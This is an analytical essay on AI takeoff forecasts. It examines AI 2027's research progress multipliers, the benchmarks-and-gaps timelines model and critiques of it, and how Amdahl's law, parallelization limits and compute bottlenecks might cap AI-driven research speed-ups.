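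The gap from SIAR to ASI would take humans the longest, at 95 years, but AI crosses it the fastest, at almost 600 times human speed on average. The first gap would take humans the least time, yet it takes up nearly half of the ten months, so the forecast for the whole period depends heavily on the initial multiplier of 5. If that multiplier were 2.6, as the rough calculation above suggests it might be, the first gap would take about 0.6 years instead of 0.4.

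The exponential rise is also an assumption. If AI's improvements took effect only at the end of each gap, the multiplier would be 5 throughout the first gap, 25 throughout the second and 250 throughout the third. The gaps would then take 0.8, 0.76 and 0.38 years. The total would be a little over 1.9 years, which is more than twice as long as with an exponential rise but still very short compared with 118 years.

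A similar choice caused more trouble in the companion model, which forecasts when the SC will arrive. That model had to fill in the multipliers between the AIs of 2025 and the SC. AI Futures Project later found that these values were much higher than those in its newer model. A bug explained about half of the difference, and the rest came from an interpolation method that was too optimistic about how much early AIs would help.

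### How far off could the multipliers be?

The wide date ranges in AI 2027's takeoff forecast reflect uncertainty about the human-only times but not about the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a single value for each multiplier and say they didn't have time to model the uncertainty. Their estimates suggest that it is large, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139 around the multiplier of 26.

The formula converts that interval into a range of calendar times. Suppose the SC's multiplier stays at 5, a SIAR still works 10 times as fast as a SAR, and an ASI still works 8 times as fast as a SIAR. The three gaps together then take about 2.1 years if the SAR's multiplier is 8, and about 0.3 years if it is 139. The highest value for the SAR is about 17 times the lowest, but the total time changes only about sevenfold, because much of it passes before the SAR exists.

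Even in the slow case, the transition is fast by ordinary standards. Sceptics who accept the human-only times but expect the transition to last decades would need to assume much lower multipliers. If the multiplier never rose above 5, the work that would take humans alone 118 years would take at least 23.6 calendar years.

Larger surveys would help with some of this. The samples are very small (six people in a Slack poll, eight friends and five interviewees), and the forecasters or their colleagues found most of these people through personal contacts. Forethought warns that its interviewees mainly represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. But the main difficulty would remain, because nobody has worked alongside thousands of colleagues who think 30 times as fast.

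### Discoveries that humans would never make

The conversion assumes that human researchers would eventually make every discovery in question, but they might never make some of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs. If a research result is similarly out of human reach, the human-only time is infinite. An AI that finds the result in a week then has an infinite multiplier, and dividing the infinite human time by that multiplier doesn't give one week.

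The forecasters acknowledge the problem and say they aren't sure how to handle it. In their scenario, the multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. They suggest reading that number loosely, as a mixture of areas where AI is 1,000 times faster than humans and areas where it makes discoveries humans never could. It can't be an ordinary average, because the multiplier in the second kind of area is infinite, which would make the average infinite too.

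The difficulty matters least for the gap from SC to SAR, where the goal is an AI with skills that some people already have. It matters most for ASI, because the median of 95 human-only years depends on the assumption that people with a fixed stock of chips could build an AI far better than themselves at every cognitive task. If they couldn't, the forecast would need another way to estimate how long AI would take to build it.

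## How do separate gaps and slowdowns add up?

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast starts from a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027 but doesn't explain why the SC would arrive then. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) address that question in *Timelines Forecast*, using a companion model with two versions. They put more weight on the "benchmarks and gaps" version, which starts from an AI that has mastered a test of AI research engineering, lists what that AI would still lack, and adds up the time needed to close each gap.

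The human-only years in the takeoff forecast assume a fixed staff and a fixed supply of chips. Lifland and Jurkovic instead count months of AI progress at the 2024 pace, when companies were quickly adding both people and chips, so their model needs a correction in case this growth slows.

### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

The test is METR's RE-Bench, whose tasks include writing training scripts and making code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic call it "saturated" when an AI averages 1.5, which is roughly what they think the best human could score in eight hours. The median human score after eight hours was 0.66, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. The forecasters then used their judgement to adjust the date. Jurkovic's 80% interval ended in November 2026, and Lifland's in January 2031.

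An AI that saturates RE-Bench could still be a long way from an SC, because the benchmark's tasks are short, need little knowledge of existing code and come with a program that scores the result. So the forecasters defined a series of milestones, each adding a new demand to those of the previous milestone. The table gives their median estimates in months at the 2024 pace, and those of two forecasters from FutureSearch.

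| Gap | What the AI must now handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Clearly specified projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
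| Specialization | The real projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 agents per human engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything else an SC needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. The forecasters had better data for the time-horizon and cost-and-speed gaps than for the other gaps. For an AI that has just saturated RE-Bench, the middle of Lifland's time-horizon range is about 2.7 hours at 80% reliability, and the milestone requires about 90 hours. That increase is about five doublings, which at three months each would take 15 months, close to the simulated median of 18.

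Most of the other gaps depend more on guesswork. For feedback loops, Lifland guessed that losing the scoring program would set an AI back by 1 to 18 months on RE-Bench. Real work gives even less feedback, so he multiplied this by 2 to 10. He then kept only 10% to 50% of the result, because an AI that can finish huge coding projects must already cope with poor feedback. This gave an interval of 0.8 to 45 months. FutureSearch's median is three times Lifland's, partly because real projects have to satisfy dozens of people whose goals are unclear and keep changing.

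Lifland estimated 6.9 months for cost and speed, based on how quickly AI had been getting cheaper, but he later found a mistake in the estimate. Done correctly, his method would have given about 0.7 years using RE-Bench data, or 1.9 years using Epoch AI's data on falling prices.

The gaps can be added together even if a company works on several skills at once, because each figure is meant to cover only the work that remains after the previous milestone. The parallel-projects gap is short because an AI that can handle very large codebases would already have most of the skills needed for parallel projects. But the forecasters have to estimate this overlap for every gap, and if they underestimate it, they count some of the same work twice.

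### Why the medians don't simply add

The true median for the whole journey is longer than the 42.5 months in Lifland's column. Suppose there are only two gaps, and each is equally likely to take 1, 4 or 16 months. Each gap has a median of 4 months, so the medians add up to 8. The nine equally likely combinations give totals of 2, 5, 5, 8, 17, 17, 20, 20 and 32 months, so the median total is 17. It is higher than 8 because a slow gap takes 12 months longer than its median, while a fast one saves only 3.

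Closing both gaps at the same time would lower the median total only from 17 months to 16, because the total would then be the longer of the two times, which is 16 months in five of the nine combinations.

Correlation between the gaps matters more. If both gaps always turn out equally hard, the only possible totals are 2, 8 and 32 months. The median is then back to 8, but the chance of the worst case rises from one in nine to one in three.

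| | One gap after the other | Both at once |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths unrelated | 17 months | 16 months |
| Lengths always equal | 8 months | 4 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation draws the gap lengths from skewed (lognormal) distributions with a correlation of 0.7, on the grounds that if one skill proves hard for AI, the others probably will too. A rough calculation that treats all of Lifland's gaps this way gives a median total of a little over 50 months, most of a year longer than the sum of the individual medians.

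### Help from AI, and slower growth in staff and chips

The model then converts these months into calendar time. Like the AI 2027 scenario, it counts software and compute as half of progress each, so

overall pace = (v + c) ÷ 2

where v is the speed of software progress, including AI's help, and c is the speed of compute growth. Both are measured relative to 2024. As AI crosses the gaps, v rises exponentially towards the progress multiplier of an SC. Lifland's median for that multiplier is 8.5 and Jurkovic's is 5.5, both higher than the 5 in the takeoff forecast. If v rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the published code covers 42.5 months of progress in about 22 months.

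The forecasters also expect the inputs to grow more slowly if the SC takes too long to arrive. They halve c from 2029, because companies would struggle to keep increasing their budgets so fast. They assume the number of human researchers also grows more slowly from about 2028, and model this by halving the human-driven part of software progress. The effect on v depends on how the work of people and AI combines.

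One possibility is that AI multiplies what people do. People and AI are then complements, and halving the human contribution halves everything, leaving v ÷ 2. The other is that AI does separate work that simply adds to what people do, and could replace it. In that case people account for 1 unit of v however much the AI contributes, so halving their part leaves v − 0.5. The forecasters didn't choose between these rules. Their code takes the geometric mean of the two results:

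new v = √(v/2 × (v − 0.5))

| v before the slowdown | AI multiplies human work | AI adds to human work | Value used | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 39% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.35 | 33% |

With v at 5, the two slowdowns together reduce the overall pace from 3 to about 1.9. The loss in v shrinks as AI improves, but under this formula it never falls below 29%. That seems high for an AI that is close to replacing the engineers, although people might still be choosing the experiments.

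The slowdowns have little effect on simulations in which the superhuman coder (SC) arrives by 2028, and mostly delay arrivals that were already late. Lifland's median date in the model was December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. All of them gave dates about a year or more later once they allowed for factors outside the model, which brought Lifland's overall median to 2030.

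In May 2025 Lifland replaced the geometric mean with a fuller calculation that combines labour and compute into research effort, with the same diminishing returns as in the takeoff forecast. This change delayed the median by about eight months. New assumptions about staff growth delayed it by roughly another four months, and new assumptions about compute growth by roughly another two. Together with some smaller changes, these moved the median to March 2030.

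The model also led its authors and their colleagues to change their forecasts. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the benchmarks-and-gaps argument was the main reason Kokotajlo moved his median for human-level AI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the timelines model.

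### If everything depends on compute

In Lifland and Jurkovic's original model, without help from AI, halving compute growth lowers the overall pace from 1 to 0.75 because software progress continues unchanged. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the pace would fall by half, because better software comes from experiments, which also need compute.

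They start by assuming that an AI's time horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by software efficiency A. They then use a standard economic model of research, in which experiment compute E produces new ideas but ideas may get harder to find as software improves. After a while, software efficiency in this model grows at a steady multiple of the growth in experiment compute:

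growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Here λ measures how much extra experiment compute speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the rate g, then

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If ε stays constant, growth in time horizon is proportional to growth in compute.

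The main evidence concerns OpenAI. Whitfill and colleagues estimated its research compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and compared it with METR's measurements of its models' time horizons. Compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies, within the model, that ε was constant too. But any other input that grew steadily in those years, such as OpenAI's staff, would have matched the growth in time horizons similarly well.

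They also looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family has several sizes trained with much the same methods, so software stays roughly fixed while compute varies. Across 30 data points, a single value of ε explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Correcting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute raised this to 95%. The estimated ε is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. However, most of these time horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

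The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. An AI that succeeds half the time on month-long tasks would then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at the old rate. For an AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

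Two checks changed the results by very different amounts. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth while staff growth continued would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Letting ε fall as models get larger lengthened the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

The theory's biggest limitation is that it leaves out AI's help with research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only limit on software progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Lifland and Jurkovic's original model is close to the opposite extreme. Once AI has raised v to 5, halving only the growth of compute lowers the overall pace from 3 to 2.75, or about 8%. The gap between 8% and 50% comes almost entirely from different assumptions about whether AI researchers can keep finding better software without much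 more experiment compute.

### Titotal's criticisms

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the timelines model, arguing that it lacked a strong theoretical basis and support from past data. Most of the critique concerned Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler version, which has no list of gaps. That version extends the trend in time horizon until AI can do tasks long enough to count as an SC, then adds a few months for cost and speed. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded several mistakes but disagreed that the model was bad overall.

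Titotal's most productive test was to run the model backwards, which gave progress multipliers below 1 for earlier years. The multiplier is the speed of research with AI relative to research without it, so these values wrongly implied that AI had once slowed research down. A bug in how the code filled in the multipliers between 2025 and the SC caused this. Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, the code used √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. In the earlier example, the correct formula would make 42.5 months of progress take about 28 calendar months instead of 22.

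Fixing the bug delayed the simpler version's median by nine months. AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The changes the two critics prompted, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in that version from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

On RE-Bench, titotal pointed out that the forecasters had guessed the upper limit of the fitted curve and then overridden the result with their own judgement, so fitting the curve added little. The guess matters because a curve that levels off below 1.5 would never reach saturation. AI Futures Project defended using judgement but basically agreed that the curve fitting had no point. They said they had been short of time, and they left it out of the next model.

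They did not change their position on whether growth in time horizon will accelerate. Lifland had given a 45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the simpler version, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and Lifland's median requirement for an SC is ten years of work, which is about 16 doublings away. Those doublings take about 73 months if each one takes 4.5 months, but about 37 months if the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Both figures leave out AI's help with research.

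Titotal objected that under this rule the starting point hardly matters. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds reaches an infinite time horizon on the same day as one that starts at 15 minutes. AI Futures Project replied that a weaker AI should also start with a longer doubling time, because how hard the next doubling is depends on what the AI can already do. That is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example. But the result is still very sensitive to a number nobody has measured. When Lifland estimated by intuition how much easier successive doublings become, he got a factor of about 0.93 from one comparison and 0.7 from another. In the formula above, those values give 64 months and 15 months. METR makes a similar complaint about the successor model, in which this one parameter could move the date of full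 coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

AI Futures Project gives two reasons to expect growth in AI time horizons to accelerate. First, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. Second, long tasks mostly require planning and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long task to another better than specialized knowledge does. The first argument implies that growth must accelerate at some point if such an AI is ever built, but gives little indication of when. Lifland guesses that the effect becomes substantial once AI can handle tasks lasting weeks to months, whereas the original model could apply it from a time horizon of 15 minutes.

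The dispute matters much less for benchmarks and gaps, where the time-horizon step covers only about five doublings. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the step takes about 12 months instead of 15.

Titotal's broader complaint was that many curves fit the same few data points, so nobody should base life decisions on one of them. AI Futures Project agreed about the curves but answered that people have to make such decisions anyway. Someone choosing whether to start law school must already guess how soon AI will change the profession, and a rough model plus intuition seems better than intuition alone. This argument supports publishing the model but isn't evidence for any particular date.

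The estimates for the individual gaps received much less attention in this exchange, even though the gaps other than time horizon make up 24.5 of Lifland's 42.5 months. The estimates are also hard to check, because when the forecasters made them, no benchmark could show whether an AI had crossed a given gap. The successor model drops the list of gaps. Like the simpler version, it extends the trend in time horizon, but with one optional gap at the end.

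## Do steps that AI cannot speed up cap the gain?

AI 2027's progress multipliers rise from 5 to 2,000. Newman named his critique of them after Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. By that law, if AI speeds up only some steps of a process, the other steps soon take up nearly all the time.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes one unit of time, and step i takes a share sᵢ of it. If AI makes step i go kᵢ times as fast, that step now takes sᵢ/kᵢ. The new length of the project is the sum of these times, so

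speed-up = 1 ÷ Σ(sᵢ/kᵢ)

If AI does half of a project's work 100 times as fast and doesn't help with the other half, the project takes 0.5/100 + 0.5 = 0.505 of its old time, a speed-up of 1.98 times. Making the first half infinitely fast would only raise this to 2. In general, if a share u of the original time stays the same, the speed-up can't exceed 1/u.

By this rule, a multiplier of 25 is possible only if at most 4% of the original time stays at the old speed. For a multiplier of 2,000, the limit is 0.05%, or 72 seconds of a 40-hour week.

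The law assumes that the steps follow one another and that AI doesn't change which steps the project needs. Much of the argument over AI 2027 is about the second assumption.

### Many kinds of work

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman argues that improving AI takes much more than designing, running and analysing experiments. Companies also collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and try out new models informally. He expects the list to grow, because fields such as law and business planning may each need their own data and experts. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others.

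Newman imagines research made up of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI barely helps with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at about human speed, so research can't go more than about 100 times as fast. He adds that this limit, known as Amdahl's law, often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a version of this objection. They imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up on each experiment to a factor of 2, but a project can speed up more than that if it needs fewer experiments. Suppose researchers learn three times as much from each experiment the AI chooses. A project that needed thirty experiments now needs ten, and each takes half as long, so the project goes six times as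 fast, even though carrying out an experiment takes as long as before.

Newman replies that progress isn't simply the product of how many experiments a company runs and how good they are. Better experiments won't clean a dataset, for example. He also expects AI to be able to carry out experiments well before it becomes good at choosing them.

That order matters most for the superhuman coder (SC), which may lack research taste. By Amdahl's law alone, coding 100 times as fast would make research 5 times as fast only if coding took up about 81% of research time. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead get most of their fivefold speedup from better use of chips, so their estimate depends on someone, human or AI, making good use of the extra coding.

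### What counts as a superhuman researcher?

Amdahl's law is a much weaker objection to the later multipliers. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that the law would limit progress once AI reaches each milestone. He did so after accepting Greenblatt's broad definition of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which leaves no task to hold research up.

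Suppose a SAR is only as good as people at the ten awkward activities in Newman's example, and these take 1% of the time. It still does them 30 times as fast, so the limit on the overall speedup rises from 100 to 1 ÷ (0.01/30) = 3,000.

Greenblatt compares this to pure mathematics, assuming that mathematicians need no computers. If there were a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, he would expect progress to be more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematics also involves many kinds of work, but these mathematicians can already do all of it or could learn to. He thinks an argument against very high multipliers for AI research has to rest on scarce compute, not on the variety of tasks.

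This argument convinces me about the multipliers, but it makes the milestones harder to reach. A company whose AI is superb at 99% of research doesn't have a SAR yet, and Amdahl's law still limits its progress until the AI masters the last 1%. So the dispute shifts to the human-only times. Newman agreed with Greenblatt that his own objection was really that either humans would need longer than 1.5 to 10 years to get from SC to SAR, or an SC would speed up research by less than the forecast assumes. Greenblatt also thinks AI 2027's multipliers are too high. He would shorten the human-only times, but on balance he expects a somewhat slower takeoff than the forecast does, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

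The two sides also differ over how evenly AI will improve. Lifland expects AI to automate coding not much earlier than less clearly defined skills, because long coding projects are also hard to check, and an AI that could handle them would already have much of what other research requires. Newman still worries that AI will improve slowly at messy tasks with no clear right answer.

Interviews with AI researchers give Newman some support. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), as in Owen's earlier interviews, participants often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out. Two participants thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of ideas. But the interviews don't show how long AI would take to catch up.

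It is also unclear whether the milestones should include data collection. Lifland says they should cover everything that researchers and engineers currently do to improve AI's research skills, but he would treat data collection separately. A company could then have a SAR and still be waiting for human experts to supply data. Greenblatt doubts that AI will ultimately need such data.

Under Amdahl's law, slowing researchers down can change a project's pace much more than speeding them up by the same factor. If a project is half human work and half waiting for machines, making the people 100 times slower makes it take 50.5 times as long, while making them 100 times faster speeds it up only 1.98 times. This weakens one commenter's attempt to make high multipliers more intuitive. The commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but only 300 mediocre researchers who think 100 times more slowly.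 It would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, the commenter argued, so the opposite change should give a large speed-up. The commenter had considered asymmetries but doubted that they were strong.

### How much work can stay with people?

A company can respond to a slow step by spending more on it, which Amdahl's law ignores. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out the cap when a research organization can move its budget around. Research output in this model is a kind of average of the output rⱼ at each task:

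research output = (average of rⱼ^θ)^(1/θ)

The number θ sets how strong the bottlenecks are. At θ = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, so very good performance on one task makes up for failure on another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is how Amdahl's law combines the speeds of different steps.

Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks, and the rest originally took a share u of the budget. If θ is below zero, progress can't speed up by more than

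cap = (1/u)^((θ−1)/θ)

The gain is capped only if θ is below zero, which means an elasticity of substitution below 1. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another.

At θ = −1 the cap is 1/u², compared with 1/u under Amdahl's law. For example, suppose two-thirds of the budget goes to human work (u = 2/3) and AI makes everything else free. If spending on human work stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.5. If the freed third of the budget also goes to human work, progress speeds up by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25.

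| Multiplier | Largest share AI can leave unimproved, by Amdahl's law | The same share in Jones's model at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 45% |
| 25 | 4% | 20% |
| 250 | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 2.2% |

These shares assume infinitely productive AI. Jones finds that more realistic AI helps more by taking over more kinds of work than by getting better at the work it already does. In an example where people start out doing half of all research tasks, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI takes over about half of the human tasks. If AI takes over 60% of them, machines must become about 100 times as productive as before to reach that speed-up, but if it takes over 80%, about 10 times is enough.

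Which column applies to an AI company depends on what the slow step is. If the slow step is checking data, the company can reassign engineers who no longer need to write code. If the company has to wait for one result before starting the next experiment, hiring more people won't help, so the stricter limit is more accurate.

The value of θ for AI research is also uncertain. Jones cites an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that put it at about −1 for the typical scientific or technological field. But that study measured how the contributions of different people combine, and the contributions of machines may combine with those of people differently. Jones expects superintelligence to speed up fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as software design, far more than fields that depend on experiments, and AI research has features of both.

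### A cap that rises as AI improves

The cap rises whenever AI learns to do another task. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether it could rise fast enough to stop mattering. In this model the share of research that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. With a fixed staff, the most research that a company can do, however much AI labour it has, is

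cap = staff × (1/human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Tadepalli's main estimate uses 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.6, so halving the human-only share raises the cap about sixfold. For progress to keep accelerating, the cap must more than double each time total research effort to date doubles.

No public data show how fast the human-only share is shrinking, so Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Judging by the lengths of the 96 tasks METR uses, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that comes from growing compute, Tadepalli finds that each doubling of research effort raises the cap about elevenfold. The cap rises fast enough in 85% of simulations.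 (Sustained acceleration also requires the same chips to supply more and more AI labour, a condition that fails more often.)

This is not a good answer to Newman, because he is worried about tasks that are hard for AI for reasons other than their length. Deciding which experiment to cancel might take a person ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of coding. METR's tasks are mostly software and research tasks with results that are easy to score, so they provide little evidence of how well AI can make such decisions.

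A list of real research tasks would be better evidence. Newman had asked for one, and Tadepalli reports that Anthropic has since sorted its own model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each. But the company published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't see which tasks AI has automated least.

### Can a million AI researchers work at once?

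Even an AI that can do every task may not make good use of a huge number of copies. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts research with ordinary production, where a second identical factory doubles output. A second research team that discovers the same algorithm as the first adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

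Standard economic models of research allow for some duplicated work, but they assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

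Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort can be useful at once:

useful research effort = the smaller of (available effort, effort that can work in parallel)

The second quantity depends on what he calls parallelization technology, such as Anthropic's tools for coordinating teams of AI agents. This technology has probably kept up with the supply of researchers in the past, but it might not improve quickly enough to do so if automation makes that supply grow very rapidly.

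| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result once AI does all the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The same as in models without this limit |
| Slower than research effort, but faster than the technology that the research is improving | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but does not keep accelerating |

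Two things make AI research hard to divide. One is what Trammell calls serial depth, meaning that some calculations in a training run can't start until others finish. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes better technology, such as faster chips. The other is coordination, since a million AI researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. AIs should find this easier than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. But today's copies also share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

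The coordination problem matters less for AI 2027 than for models that rely mainly on the number of researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland already assume steeply diminishing returns to extra researchers, and their multipliers above 25 come from better research taste, which Trammell treats as a separate source of progress.

Serial depth is a bigger problem for the forecast. The forecast's median time for the last step, from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence, is 0.16 years, or about 58 days. If that step requires two month-long training runs, and the second builds on the results of the first, the runs alone take up all of that time. Better taste could reduce the number of runs but couldn't shorten either one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise treats the time for one pass through the feedback loop as important and neglected.

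Researchers have barely begun to measure these limits. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. This would show how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones mostly repeat work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. The experiment has to separate the effect of repeated work from the tendency of any problem to get harder as the easy improvements run out.

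According to a March 2026 estimate in *Does AI speed up research?*, AI agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but running an agent twice didn't give two weeks' worth. The paper's explanation is that the agents could reach only the easier improvements. If so, better coordination wouldn't have helped much, and the agents needed to become more capable.

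## How much does limited compute hold back faster researchers?

The cap in Tadepalli's model comes from work that only people can do. Limited compute for experiments could impose a separate cap, even at a company whose AIs do all the work, because a million capable researchers would still have to share the chips. Tadepalli leaves that limit to future research, but others have argued about it at length.

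Their arguments mostly use a constant-elasticity production function. It is the same kind of average as in Benjamin Jones's model of research tasks, but with just two inputs:

research output = (aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is experiment compute. Both equal 1 today, so output does too. The weight a measures how much research currently depends on compute. If a is 0.5, 1% more compute raises output by about 0.5%. The number ρ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − ρ), so it is below 1 whenever ρ is negative.

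Suppose compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and output can't rise above a^(1/ρ) times today's output. With equal weights (a = 0.5) and ρ = −0.4, that cap is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, C^a × L^(1−a), which has no cap.

| ρ | Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
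|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

The choice of ρ hardly matters with ten times the labour, but it makes a great deal of difference to AI 2027's later multipliers. If ρ were −0.4, no amount of labour would reach the multiplier of 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume for a superhuman AI researcher, let alone 2,000.

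### A number borrowed from factories

Sceptics of very fast progress argue that nobody can tell which ideas work without testing them. Careful planning gets more out of each chip, but once the experiments are as good as they can be, extra researchers add nothing. Progress would then slow, because each new improvement takes more experiments to find than the last.

Epoch AI quantified this argument with an estimate from manufacturing, acknowledging that there was no good estimate for AI research itself. The economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American factories, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.4. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calculates that this value would cap software progress at about six times today's pace. Other economic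 estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives caps from about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, while automation could raise research labour by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure what happens when a firm has more workers, not when its workers get smarter or think faster.

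Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods, when firms have time to reorganize. The economist Charles Jones (a different Jones from the one who modelled research tasks) suggests that firms eventually invent ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. That could take a factory decades, but Davidson thinks fast AIs might reorganize a research company in days or weeks. The new methods would still need testing, and if the tests use large experiments, thinking faster won't shorten them much.

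Davidson also argues more directly that a low cap is hard to believe. With unlimited labour, a company could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop them early and optimize all of its software. A washing-machine factory would have few comparable options. He finds a cap below 10 implausible and even one below 30 doubtful, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. These figures are his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could still believe in a low cap.

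He also points out that in the formula the scarcest input limits progress, but AI might improve by several independent routes. For example, a company might make a lot of progress with better training data or better scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and use tools. If even one route needs few chips, researchers can concentrate on it. But that route would have to keep producing improvements after the easy ones were gone.

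Davidson says the choice between a ρ of −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests it matters sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. Overall, he tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

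### Chips or large experiments?

Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can test twice as many ideas on models of that ability. Labour and experiments then both grow, so the cap rises even though the number of chips stays the same.

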